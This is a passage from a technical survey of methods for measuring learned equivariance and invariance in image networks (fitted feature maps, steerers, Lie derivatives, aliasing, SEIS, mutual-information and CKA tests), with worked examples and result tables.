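Lenc and Vedaldi compare the network's error when P_g alone moves the feature positions with its error under the full map M_g, which also applies F_g to the channels. If the two errors are the same, the channels must already be invariant, because they need no further correction. For left-right flips, the difference in error shrinks with depth. In the early layers, P_g alone clearly harms performance. It puts each edge in the right place but leaves its direction reversed, so the later layers receive a combination of features that no ordinary image produces.

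The weights in F_g can also be used to identify invariant channels. Each row of F_g predicts one channel, and if the row's weight is almost entirely on that same channel, the channel is nearly invariant. Lenc and Vedaldi rank the channels by this criterion and replace the highest-ranked rows of F_g with rows that copy the channel up to a scale factor. They count how many rows they can replace before classification gets more than 5 per cent worse than with the original F_g.

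| AlexNet layer | Left-right flip | Vertical flip | Shrinking by a factor of √2 | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (96 channels) | 54.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% | 43.8% |
| 2 (256 channels) | 51.2% | 17.6% | 27.0% | 10.5% |
| 3 (384 channels) | 62.0% | 34.4% | 76.8% | 31.3% |
| 4 (384 channels) | 89.3% | 32.3% | 98.4% | 26.3% |
| 5 (256 channels) | 99.6% | 18.4% | 98.4% | 21.9% |

In layer 5, 255 of 256 channels are invariant to left-right flips, but only 47 are invariant to vertical flips. This is consistent with the training data, which includes mirrored photographs but few upside-down ones. Depth alone does not produce invariance, since layer 2 has a smaller share of invariant channels than layer 1 for all four transformations. The percentages depend on the 5 per cent tolerance, so comparing columns is more informative than looking at any single figure.

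### Smaller feature error, worse classification

For AlexNet under vertical flips, Lenc and Vedaldi compared maps fitted to the features with maps trained on labels. In the first two layers, fitting to the features by forward selection worked better because it needed fewer images and had a smaller feature error, while classification results were similar. The best setting used 25 coefficients per output from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so these maps are much less sparse than those for HOG.

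From the third layer on, forward selection still had a clearly smaller feature error, but the map trained on labels classified much better. This can happen because the distance between feature vectors depends only on the size of the errors, not on whether they affect the classification. Suppose a classifier uses feature b and ignores feature a. A map that predicts a perfectly but misses b by 1 has a squared error of 1. A second map that predicts b perfectly but misses a by 3 has a squared error of 9, but only the second map leaves the classifier's output unchanged.

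Some of this irrelevant error may come from negative feature values. AlexNet passes its features through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so predicting exactly how negative a feature was makes no difference to the rest of the network. Lenc and Vedaldi tested this by fitting maps with the error measured after ReLU. Classification with these maps was slightly better than with those from forward selection but still slightly worse than with those trained on labels, and the feature error still did not predict classification performance well. They conclude that distance between hidden features is only a proxy for what matters to the task. That is right if the question is whether the rest of the network can use the predicted features. There is less reason to prefer the map trained on labels when studying how the features themselves change under a flip, because the labels test only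 the differences that this particular classifier responds to.

Maps fitted only to features can be useful for other tasks. To estimate how far a cat's head is tilted, a program can rotate the photograph in steps of ten degrees and compute new features each time, or it can compute the features once and apply a fitted map for each angle. With HOG, using the maps took 0.8 milliseconds per angle instead of 18.2, but the average error rose from 14.9 to 17.0 degrees. With AlexNet, the error fell from 13.3 to 11.6 degrees at layer 3 but rose from 10.1 to 13.4 at layer 5. Always guessing the same angle gives an error of 23.8 degrees. Lenc and Vedaldi had fitted the maps on general images without cats.

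### An error that takes the size of the change into account

A feature error needs a scale, for the same reason that an invariance score does. Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, divide it by the distance that the transformation moves the features:

ρ_g = average of ‖φ(x) − M′_g φ(gx)‖ / ‖φ(x) − φ(gx)‖.

Here M′_g maps the features of the transformed image back to those of the original. The ratio is 0 for perfect equivariance and 1 if M′_g leaves the features unchanged. It is undefined (0/0) for exactly invariant features, and a tiny remaining error can make it large for almost invariant ones, so a separate invariance score is needed alongside it.

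Jayaraman and Grauman used the measure on networks that they trained to respond predictably to camera movement. Their data included 24,300 pictures of 25 toys, taken from different heights and angles. To rule out a network that outputs zero for every image, they also required different movements to produce different features. Without training on labels, the average ρ_g was 0.03, while a comparison network trained to give neighbouring views similar features scored 0.38. When they trained for recognition as well, the figures rose to 0.61 and 0.64. A network trained only for recognition scored 0.92, meaning that a linear map reduced its feature change by only 8 per cent. This doesn't contradict the AlexNet results, because moving a camera around a toy reveals some surfaces and hides others, while a flip only rearranges pixels.

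### Do the maps compose?

If g and h are transformations and gh means applying h first and then g, the corresponding maps should satisfy

M_gh = M_g M_h.

If equivariance is exact, M_gh and M_g M_h must agree on every feature vector that comes from an image, because the features of ghx are both M_gh φ(x) and M_g φ(hx), and the latter equals M_g M_h φ(x). The two maps may still differ on vectors that no image produces.

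Fitted maps are approximate, and Lenc and Vedaldi's objective fits each one separately, so errors can accumulate when maps are applied repeatedly. Suppose a fitted quarter-turn map shrinks some pattern in the features to 0.8 of its proper size. Four quarter turns return the image to its original orientation, but four applications of the map leave the pattern at 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 of its original size. Least squares and ridge regression are prone to this shrinkage because they predict values close to the average for features they cannot predict well. Errors can also grow because each map is fitted to real features but, from the second application on, receives the imperfect output of the previous application.

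Composition is useful because a few maps can then cover many transformations. Jayaraman and Grauman point out that multiplying a map for turning the camera right by a map for turning it up gives a map for the diagonal movement. They tested diagonal movements that were absent from training and found an error of 0.04, against 0.03 for the movements in training. This is encouraging, but they solved for the maps after training, on separate images. The result therefore shows that a good linear map exists for the diagonal movement, but not that it equals the product of the other two.

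Mathematicians call a family of matrices that obeys the composition rule a representation of the group, a different use of the word from "image representation". *Equivariant deep learning with applications in computer vision* (Bökman, 2024) gives the example of rotation matrices in the plane, where multiplying the matrices for two angles gives the matrix for the sum of the angles.

### Steerers

Composition can also be built into the map. *Steerers* (Bökman, Edstedt and colleagues, 2023) does this for keypoint descriptors, the vectors a program uses to recognise the same physical point in two photographs. A steerer is a matrix that turns a point's descriptor into the descriptor that point would have if the photograph were rotated.

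Upright SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor of 128 numbers, has an exact steerer for quarter turns. Like HOG, it consists of gradient histograms, but a quarter turn moves its bins exactly onto one another, so the steerer is a permutation. For learned descriptors, Bökman and colleagues fit a single 256 × 256 matrix ρ for a quarter turn and use ρ² and ρ³ for two and three quarter turns. The only remaining condition is that ρ⁴ be the identity. For rotations by any angle α, they fit a matrix G and use the matrix exponential exp(αG), so steering by α and then by β is the same as steering by α + β.

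They froze two existing descriptors, DeDoDe-B and DeDoDe-G, which had been trained without rotated images, and trained only the steerer. The test was to work out the relative position of two cameras from matched points, with a score from 0 to 100 that rewards errors below five degrees. In one version, they rotated the second photograph of each pair by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The program tried all four powers of the steerer and kept the one that produced the most matches.

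| Descriptor | Upright pairs | Turned pairs, no steerer | Turned pairs, with steerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDoDe-B | 49 | 12 | 43 |
| DeDoDe-G | 52 | 13 | 31 |

The scores of 12 and 13 are about a quarter of the upright scores. A quarter of the pairs remain upright, so this is what we would expect if matching failed completely on all the others. A single matrix recovers most of the loss for DeDoDe-B and under half of it for DeDoDe-G.

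Bökman and colleagues adapt a theorem that offers an explanation for why a descriptor trained without rotated photographs can still have a steerer. Suppose that rotating two photographs together leaves the dot product between any two of their descriptors unchanged. The distances and angles between descriptors then also stay the same, so some orthogonal matrix maps the old descriptors to the new ones, and that matrix is a steerer. A good matching method should roughly meet this condition, because rotating both photographs together doesn't change which points match. Small details such as corners also occur in every orientation within upright photographs, so training already includes rotated examples of them.

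Training the descriptor and steerer together, with a keypoint detector retrained on rotated images, gave DeDoDe-B scores of 51 on upright pairs and 50 on rotated pairs. Training the descriptor to be invariant gave 48 and 47. The equivariant descriptor did slightly better on both tests, probably because an invariant one cannot use orientation to tell points apart.

Joint training did not always produce a matrix that obeys the composition rule. ρ⁴ leaves features unchanged only if every eigenvalue of ρ (the factor by which ρ multiplies a particular direction in feature space) is 1, −1, i or −i. Many of the 256 eigenvalues moved close to these values, but others did not, and the outcome depended on the starting values. Some eigenvalues became much smaller than the rest, and removing their directions did not reduce matching performance, so the composition rule failed partly in directions that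 were unnecessary for the task.

*Affine steerers for structured keypoint description* (2024) extends the method to any smooth distortion of an image. Near each point, such a distortion is approximately linear, so the corresponding steerer is applied to the descriptor there. One run of the network can then supply descriptors for many distorted versions of a photograph.

### Why ReLU networks allow a narrower search

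A steerer may mix all the numbers in a descriptor. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) explains why far fewer maps are possible inside a ReLU network if every step, including ReLU, is equivariant. A map on the features before ReLU must then have a counterpart after it. Suppose the map adds two features together. For the features (1, −1), the sum is 0, and ReLU leaves it at 0. If ReLU comes first, the features become (1, 0) and their sum is 1. No fixed matrix applied after ReLU gives the right result for all inputs. The only invertible maps that work reorder the features and multiply each by a positive number.

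In the two-number "image" of Kvinge and colleagues, for example, swapping the numbers changed the features from (2, 3) to (6, 1). The map that sends (a, b) to (2b, a/2) only reorders and rescales the features. The features are equivariant because this map predicts the effect of the swap for every such image.

In a convolutional network, a map for left-right flips then consists of P_g and a permutation of the channels, so every filter must be symmetric or have a mirror image in the same layer. Finding this permutation takes a much smaller search than fitting F_g freely. However, an equivariant network need not have equivariant layers, so this test can miss one. Bökman and Kahl describe a network with a hidden feature that copies the first of two inputs and an output that multiplies this feature by zero. Swapping the inputs never changes the output, but the hidden feature contains no information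 about the second input, so no map can predict the feature's value after the swap. In a less artificial case, an important pattern appears in both orientations in every image. A small network can then recognise only one orientation and still be invariant on the images it receives.

To test a trained network, they flip all its filters, find the permutation that best matches the flipped channels to the original ones, and average the weights of the two versions. If the matched filters are identical, averaging changes nothing. Otherwise accuracy falls, and the relative drop measures how far the network is from being equivariant in every layer.

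| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | Accuracy after averaging | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer standard training | 80.3% | 75.9% | 5.5% |
| Older standard training | 76.1% | 72.5% | 3.8% |
| Older training plus a penalty for changing under flips | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| DINO, trained without labels | 75.3% | 62.4% | 16.6% |

For comparison, averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, even after matching their channels. Channels throughout the supervised networks therefore come close to having mirror-image counterparts, and those in a network trained with an explicit penalty come closer still.

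DINO's output changes less under flips than that of either network with standard training, yet DINO loses far more accuracy after averaging. Its layers may encode flips in some other way. The matching method may also have missed the right permutation, as it sometimes did in networks with built-in mirrored twins, where Bökman and Kahl knew the correct answer. They tested only left-right flips and searched only for permutations without rescaling, so a large drop in accuracy does not prove that a layer lacks an equivariance map.

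### Maps for current transformer encoders

The restriction to permutations does not carry over directly to vision transformers, which generally use other activation functions, so tests on these models need a broader family of maps. DeDoDe-G, a descriptor built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder, provides some indirect evidence. Bökman and colleagues fixed a steerer in advance and trained the rest of the descriptor to fit it. The trained descriptor scored 52 on upright pairs and 53 on rotated ones. DINOv2's features thus retain enough information for equivariant descriptors, although the trained part may produce much of the equivariance.

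*What DINO saw* (2026) reports a test of DINOv2 that resembles applying P_g alone. The test transforms an image, computes its features, moves them back to their original positions and passes them to a linear probe trained to assign each part of an image to an object class. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.762 for untransformed images and 0.760 after a cyclic shift, but 0.476 after a vertical flip and 0.456 after a quarter turn. So the channels are close to invariant under shifts but far from invariant under flips and rotations. Scores fell by similar amounts in a version of the model without position embeddings, so these are not the main cause. The experiment has no equivalent of F_g. Fitting a map that also mixed the channels could show whether the features change predictably or the model recognises upside-down objects less well.

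*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) fits maps to DINOv2's embeddings and compares a general linear map with an orthogonal one. It scores the maps by R², the share of the variation that a map explains. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative for one that is worse than always predicting the average.

| Transformation | R², general linear map | R², orthogonal map |
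|---|---|---|
| Shift by 10 pixels in one direction | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Shift by 50 pixels in one direction | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Shift by 30 pixels in both directions | 0.71 | −0.06 |
| Quarter turn within the image plane | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Turn by 30° out of the plane (X axis) | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Turn by 90° out of the plane (Y axis) | 0.27 | −0.25 |

The paper's conclusion that no valid linear map exists for rotations out of the image plane is too strong, because it rests on the orthogonal fits. A negative orthogonal score rules out a good orthogonal map, but general linear maps still explain 27 to 36 per cent of the variation for these rotations. The diagonal shift has a negative orthogonal score too, yet a general linear map explains 71 per cent of its variation. Turning an object out of the plane also reveals hidden surfaces, so even a perfect description of the first image would not determine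 the second.

The 90-degree rotation within the plane is a more informative test, because it hides nothing. A general linear map explains only 45 per cent of the variation, which suggests that these embeddings are far from linearly equivariant to rotation. But the AlexNet experiments showed that a poor fit to the features does not measure how much of the unexplained variation a later task would need.

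## Equivariance tested without fitting a map

Fitting M_g requires training images and a separate regression for every layer and transformation, and a bad fit may only mean that the regression failed. Other tests instead assume a particular M_g, choose one from a small set of candidates, or check only whether a suitable map could exist. What each test can detect depends on the assumption it makes in place of the fit.

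### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, work with transformations that come in any size, such as a rotation by an angle t or a shift by a fraction t of the image width. Write g_t for the transformation and M_t for its assumed effect on the features. If φ(g_t x) = M_t φ(x), then undoing M_t must bring back the original features:

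M_t⁻¹ φ(g_t x) = φ(x) for every t.

The left side must therefore stay constant as t grows from zero. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it changes:

Lφ(x) = d/dt [M_t⁻¹ φ(g_t x)] at t = 0.

The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of ‖Lφ(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of features. Automatic differentiation, which is also used in training, can compute the derivative exactly.

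Suppose the "image" is a point (a, b) in the plane and g_t rotates it by the angle t. The feature a² + b² doesn't change under rotation, so its Lie derivative is zero when M_t is the identity. The feature a becomes a cos t − b sin t, which changes at the rate −b at t = 0. Now take both coordinates as features, so that φ(a, b) = (a, b). The Lie derivative is zero if M_t is the matching rotation, but if M_t is the identity it is (−b, a), which is as long as the feature vector. The measured error therefore depends on which M_t is assumed, even though the features are perfectly equivariant.

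For a classifier, Gruver and colleagues use the output probabilities as φ and the identity as M_t, because a slightly rotated image of a dog still shows a dog. For layers with a grid, they assume that M_t moves the positions and leaves the channels unchanged.

If the Lie derivative is zero for every image, the network is also equivariant to large rotations, because a large rotation is a sequence of tiny ones. A small average error does not guarantee this, because small errors can add up. Gruver and colleagues accept this limitation, partly because full equivariance would include shifts by 75 per cent of the image, and a classifier should not necessarily ignore shifts that large.

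### Assigning the error to layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, which makes it possible to ask which layers break equivariance. Let h be the first part of a network, f the rest, and N_t the assumed effect of the transformation on the final output. Inserting M_t M_t⁻¹ between the two parts changes nothing:

N_t⁻¹ f(h(g_t x)) = N_t⁻¹ f(M_t · M_t⁻¹ h(g_t x)).

Differentiating at t = 0 gives

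L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · (Lh)(x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, which describes how strongly each output responds to each hidden feature. The first term is the error that f itself introduces. The second is the error of h after f has amplified or damped it. Repeating the split gives one term per layer, and the terms add up to the error of the whole network.

The terms are vectors and can cancel, so their lengths may add up to more than the total error. The split also depends on M_t, although the total doesn't. Suppose rotating the image moves positions in a hidden layer and also mixes its channels, and the next layer handles the mixing correctly. If M_t only moves positions, the first layer has an error term and the second has an equal and opposite one.

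In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to activation functions and layers that reduce resolution. In vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (which combine patches using fixed learned weights instead of attention), the largest share came from the first step, which turns patches into vectors. The other nonlinear operations, including attention and normalisation, contributed about equally to the rest. For ResNet-50, the breakdown was almost the same for shifts, rotations and rescaling. This suggests a common cause, which Gruver and colleagues identify as aliasing.

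### Aliasing

Aliasing occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern it samples, so that fine detail looks like coarse detail. For example, if a row of eight pixels contains a wave with three full cycles, keeping every second pixel leaves the values 1, 0, −1, 0, which look like a single cycle of a coarser wave. If the original wave moves one pixel to the right, the four values become −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71. This is the coarse wave moved three of the original pixels to the left, so the features move in the opposite direction from the image.

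Gruver and colleagues prove how much error this causes. For a one-dimensional signal that shifts at speed v, the formula is

‖L‖² = (2πv)² × the sum of H_n² (alias(n) − n)² over all n.

Here H_n is the strength of the wave with n cycles, and alias(n) is the number of cycles it seems to have after sampling, with a minus sign if it seems to move backwards. The wave with three cycles seems to have −1, which gives a factor of (−1 − 3)² = 16. A wave with one cycle still seems to have one after sampling, so it adds no error.

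Activation functions also cause aliasing, because they create finer detail. For example, squaring a wave with three cycles produces one with six, which is too fine for eight pixels. This aliasing affects equivariance to fractional shifts, which depend on the values between grid points, but not to whole-pixel shifts, because an activation function treats every position alike. A test that uses only whole-pixel shifts therefore misses the aliasing that activation functions cause.

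Michaeli and Soudry support this experimentally by removing the suspected cause. Their alias-free XCiT filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution and around each activation function. It also omits position embeddings and uses a form of normalisation that preserves shift-equivariance. In the smallest model, the share of labels that stay the same after a half-pixel shift rose from 82.0 to 98.7 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. The original and alias-free models use the same kind of attention, so the gain must come from the other changes. Filtering alone would not be enough for an ordinary vision transformer because, as Michaeli and Soudry point out, standard self-attention is not shift-equivariant.

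### Hundreds of pretrained models

Gruver and colleagues computed the output error of 410 pretrained classifiers for shifts, rotations and shears. More accurate models had lower output error. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than transformers or Mixers, and many transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. Two other measures, which used shifts of up to ten pixels, showed similar trends.

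Adding a blur before each reduction in resolution is meant to make a network more equivariant to shifts. It lowered the equivariance error of ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and newer training recipes lowered errors more. One such recipe, applied to the similar ResNeXt-50, relies on blending images or pasting parts of one into another, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

The correlation with accuracy does not prove that equivariance makes networks accurate. Gruver and colleagues suspect that accurate models have learned to suppress aliasing, which would explain why their equivariance errors are also lower for hyperbolic rotations, a distortion that training did not encourage them to tolerate. The evidence for brightening is unclear, because the researchers report no significant correlation with accuracy in the text but a weak one in a figure caption.

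LEE also has no natural scale, and a constant output has zero error. For models of three-dimensional data, *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) expresses the error as a percentage of the loss, which is more meaningful. To calculate it, one rotates an input in many ways, undoes the rotation on each prediction and averages the results. For squared error, the loss is exactly the loss of the average prediction plus the spread of the individual predictions around it. Perfect equivariance would reduce the spread to zero.

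Michaeli and Soudry (2025) still describe vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. Part of their disagreement with Gruver and colleagues may come from the size of the shift. In Michaeli and Soudry's crop tests, the plain vision transformer ranked higher under fractional shifts than under whole-pixel ones, and LEE measures only the limit of very small shifts. But shift size can't be the whole explanation, since Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of several pixels. Gruver and colleagues also compared models of equal accuracy, while a general statement about transformers may not be limited to such models. Both results describe only the network's output, and the two architectures differ more in earlier layers.

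### Matching channels by correlation

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, look for a partner for each channel. They compute the features of a transformed image and compare each channel with all the channels of the original image, after moving the grid positions of the original as the transformation requires:

score of channel c = max over c′ of corr(φ(gx)_c, [g φ(x)]_c′).

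The correlation is computed across positions in the grid. Two channels that a flip exchanges, such as those for rising and falling edges, are paired with each other. Invariance is measured by comparing each channel only with itself.

They use correlation instead of cosine similarity because cosine similarity rises when all activations have a large positive mean. In a ResNet-44, cosine-based invariance scores followed the average activation from layer to layer, with a correlation of 0.63. With centred scores, this correlation fell to 0.11. Some of the apparent change in invariance with depth may therefore only be a change in average activation.

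As a check, they built two small networks by hand, one with rotation-symmetric filters and one whose filters were rotated copies of one another. Both got the expected perfect scores. But the method cannot recognise equivariance that mixes channels. Suppose a transformation swaps a and b, and two channels compute a + b and a − b. The second channel only changes sign, but no channel matches the result. The method is also restricted to transformations that map the grid onto itself, such as quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts, so it misses the aliasing from activation functions. The best of many correlations also tends to be positive even by chance, so wide layers tend to score higher.

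### Two scores from one comparison

With SEIS, Lin and colleagues use SVCCA to compare features before and after a transformation. They avoid CCA's need for more images than features by making each grid position a column of the data table and each channel of each image a row. A layer with 4 × 4 positions and 512 channels, tested on 100 images, then gives 16 columns and 51,200 rows.

The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. It is high if weighted sums over positions in the original features can predict weighted sums over positions in the transformed ones. For the invariance score, each correlation is multiplied by the cosine between the two sets of weights. For example, if a sum over the left half of the grid before a flip matches a sum over the right half afterwards, the correlation is 1, but the cosine is 0 because the weights do not overlap. The pair therefore counts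 fully towards the equivariance score but adds nothing to the invariance score.

To validate the scores, Lin and colleagues directly shifted, rotated or rescaled the features from one convolutional layer. The equivariance score stayed above 0.85, while the invariance score fell sharply. Random pairs scored near zero on both.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and tested it with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 per cent and rescaling of up to 10 per cent. The equivariance score was about 0.9 in early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the training data. Training on images altered in the same ways raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.4 to 0.6.

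The invariance scores quoted earlier for the deepest layer are less consistent. Without augmentation, Lin and colleagues report 0.34 in one experiment and 0.28 in another, which a shorter version of the paper rounds to 0.3. They do not explain the difference, which could come from separate training runs or different random transformations. With augmentation the score is 0.41, so the gain is either 0.07 or 0.13, depending on the baseline.

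SEIS compares each channel only with itself, so it misses transformations that mix channels. Schlesinger and colleagues showed this with a steerable network, whose design fixes how rotating an image moves positions and mixes channels. When they applied only the correct channel mixing, SEIS scored the features as if the information had been lost.

### A test based on mutual information

Schlesinger and colleagues require no knowledge of M_g at all. Under a group of transformations M_g has an inverse, so if φ is equivariant, φ(x) determines φ(gx) and φ(gx) determines φ(x). They check this with normalised mutual information:

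NMI(Y, Y′) = 2 I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

Here Y and Y′ are the features before and after the transformation. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y, and the mutual information I(Y; Y′) is the average number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. NMI equals 1 only if each determines the other, so any lower value rules out equivariance.

They tried this on all 65,536 possible images of 4 × 4 pixels with values of 1 or −1, using two classic filters. The Sobel filter measures how brightness changes from left to right. It multiplies the left column of a 3 × 3 block by −1, −2 and −1 and the right column by 1, 2 and 1, and adds up the results. Three blocks show what rotation does to its output:

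| Block of pixels | Output | After a half turn | After a clockwise quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right column 1, the rest −1 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Top row 1, the rest −1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A half turn always reverses the sign, because it swaps the filter's positive and negative columns. This rule predicts every output, so NMI is 1. A test based on the assumption that outputs only move to new positions would compare the filter's −8 with 8 and give a large error, even though the filter is exactly equivariant.

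For a quarter turn there is no such rule, because the last two blocks both output 0, but after the turn one outputs 8 and the other 0. Over all the images, NMI is 0.195, since the original output contains only 1.27 of the 6.49 bits in the rotated one. Shuffling the pairs lowers NMI to about 0.03, so the dependence is real but far from complete. The Laplacian filter, which compares a pixel with its neighbours on all sides, has an NMI of 1 at every quarter turn.

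These figures depend on deliberately making the outputs coarse. Schlesinger and colleagues reduced each output value to one of two levels and summed the values in each quadrant of the image. Without this step, the test cannot distinguish real equivariance from chance, because if every image has a different output, any pairing of the outputs is one-to-one, even a random one. Raw images, with no filter, have an NMI of 1 both before and after shuffling. For the Laplacian, the shuffled pairs share 0.8 of 7.3 bits when the outputs are coarse, but 14.4 bits at full resolution.

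Network features almost never repeat, so nearly every layer would pass, just as some M_g exists for any invertible φ.

### A test based on CKA

For trained networks, Schlesinger and colleagues instead compute CKA between the features of a set of images and those of the transformed images. If an orthogonal M_g maps the first set of features to the second, it preserves the dot products between feature vectors, and CKA is 1. A score below 1 rules out equivariance with an orthogonal M_g, so they can test for it without fitting the matrix.

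They compared this test with LEE on sets of points in the plane, using one network with rotation equivariance built in and three ordinary ones. Lower values indicate more equivariance.

| Network | LEE, assuming invariance | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in equivariance | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained with rotated data | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotated data | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

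LEE, here divided by the size of the features, ranks the equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The equivariant network's value of 1 matches that of the rotating point (a, b) above, whose error under the wrong assumption is as large as the features. The untrained network scores well because its features are nearly constant. With the correct M_t, the Lie derivative would be zero for the equivariant network, so these results do not discredit the method, but they show that it depends heavily on knowing M_t.

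CKA has the opposite weakness, because it can reject exactly equivariant features if M_g isn't orthogonal. If a flip swaps two features, the dot products between images stay the same, so CKA is 1. If the network triples the first feature, the flip turns (3a, b) into (3b, a), and CKA drops to 0.35 for the three images in the earlier worked example, although a simple rule still predicts the new features perfectly. For rotations and other compact groups, one can always choose features that make M_g orthogonal, but training may not find them. Schlesinger and colleagues assume that it approximately does.

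The effect is stronger with arbitrary relabelling. When the researchers replaced each distinct output of the Laplacian with another, without merging any, CKA fell almost to chance while mutual information stayed at its maximum. In another case, they added squares of weighted sums, which resemble quantities that real networks compute. Mutual information was still perfect, and CKA was 0.74, compared with 0.007 for the Sobel filter under a quarter turn. Fitted linear maps left errors of about 0.7 for the equivariant filter, so anyone relying on them could easily have rejected it.

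CKA is also insensitive to small, widespread errors, the kind that LEE detects best. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by about 115 degrees and compared a steerable network's features with the exact prediction. Discarding grid positions without filtering raised the relative error from 0.134 to 0.217, while blurring before discarding them reduced it to 0.153. CKA was about 0.999 in all three cases, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for shuffled pairs, because aliasing changed every feature a little but left the pattern of similarities between images almost intact.

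### Why a perfect score is not enough

Schlesinger and colleagues describe both of their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The mutual information condition is insufficient mainly because it doesn't require the maps to be simple. In their exhaustive test, which includes every image and all its rotated copies, an NMI of 1 for every rotation implies a consistent set of maps. But these maps may be arbitrary look-up tables, so even encrypted pixels would pass. On a sample of images with distinct features, a perfect score doesn't show that the same map would work for the next image.

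A CKA of 1 is more informative, because it requires the transformation to preserve the pattern of dot products between features. An orthogonal map then relates the two sets of features, up to a uniform scaling and an added constant. This is guaranteed only for the images in the test. It also doesn't ensure that the map for a half turn equals the map for a quarter turn applied twice, unless the test set also contains the quarter-turned images. And a CKA of 1 doesn't distinguish invariance from equivariance, since features that are identical before and after the transformation also score 1.

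### What architecture and augmentation contribute

Convolution looks more important for equivariance in measurements inside networks than in LEE measurements at the output. Bruintjes and colleagues compared four convolutional networks with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. The convolutional networks scored higher on equivariance to both shifts and rotations in the early and middle layers. But after the final pooling step, which averages over all positions, the vision transformer was the most equivariant to rotation. High equivariance in the final representation therefore doesn't imply high equivariance in earlier layers.

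SEIS shows a similar difference. In ResNet-101, equivariance falls from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. In a vision transformer, it starts at 0.44, rises to about 0.59 and ends at 0.47. The transformer's invariance score stays between 0.03 and 0.06, which is hard to distinguish from no invariance because Schlesinger and colleagues got 0.08 for unrelated images, though with a different network. Removing or scrambling the transformer's position embeddings lowered its average equivariance from 0.56 to about 0.46.

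Augmentation has a more consistent effect, but only if it matches the transformation. Bruintjes and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 with several kinds of augmentation. Random crops, which shift the image, raised shift equivariance from the middle layers onwards, as did RandAugment, a mixture of random changes. Left-right flips did not raise it, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered it in the middle layers. However, the newer recipe that Gruver and colleagues credit with a lower output error includes CutMix, so the benefit may come from the recipe's other components.

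Bruintjes and colleagues found less shift equivariance in networks with more channels, even though their matching method favors wide layers. They suggest that a small network benefits more from an economical representation.

A network can also become equivariant without any transformations in its training data. Bruintjes and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on three versions of a digit dataset, with digits that were upright, rotated with the same label, or rotated with a different label for each orientation. Rotation equivariance was about the same in all three cases until the late layers. In the early and middle layers it was much higher than invariance, so the networks had learned separate channels for different orientations of the same pattern. One likely reason that upright digits were enough is that they already contain strokes in many directions.

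Schlesinger and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, from image recognition to predicting fluid flow, with ten training runs for each combination of task and model. Training on rotated data usually raised CKA in the last layer. The exception was colouring black-and-white photographs, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position.

How far learned equivariance extends beyond the training data is less clear. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar gaps. On rotated handwritten digits, where training covers every angle, a pretrained transformer misclassified 1.14 per cent, compared with 0.68 per cent for the best network with built-in rotation equivariance and 2.28 per cent for an early one. Training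 can therefore replace a built-in symmetry on a familiar task, although the transformer was pretrained on much more data.

A transformer's internal computations may affect which symmetries it learns easily. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on three-dimensional point clouds with a limited number of transformed copies. It learned shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling most easily, combinations of these less easily, and distortions that change angles least easily. Attention compares two points using a weighted product of their coordinates, xᵢᵀBxⱼ. If B is a multiple of the identity, this is proportional to their dot product, which doesn't change when both points rotate together. In the trained network, the attention patterns stayed nearly the same under rotation. The network also remained largely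 invariant to larger transformations than it had seen in training. These results may not carry over to images, because rotating a picture changes the contents of its patches instead of rotating a list of coordinates.

Testing a network for equivariance before training shows how much comes from the architecture rather than from training. *REViT-v2* (2026) does this for a transformer designed to be equivariant to rotations and reflections. With the weights still random, it compares the features of 1,024 ImageNet photographs with the values equivariance predicts. For an ordinary network, the same test needs a baseline, because nearly constant features also give a tiny error.

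## Which transformations can be read from the features

Features may also reveal which transformation someone applied to an image, or how strong it was. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small predictor trained on frozen features. They transform many images with g_θ, where θ is a randomly chosen setting such as a compression level, and fit a simple function h so that

h(φ(g_θ x)) ≈ θ for every image x and setting θ.

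An equivariance map predicts the transformed image's features from φ(x). A probe predicts the transformation from the transformed image's features, usually without access to the original.

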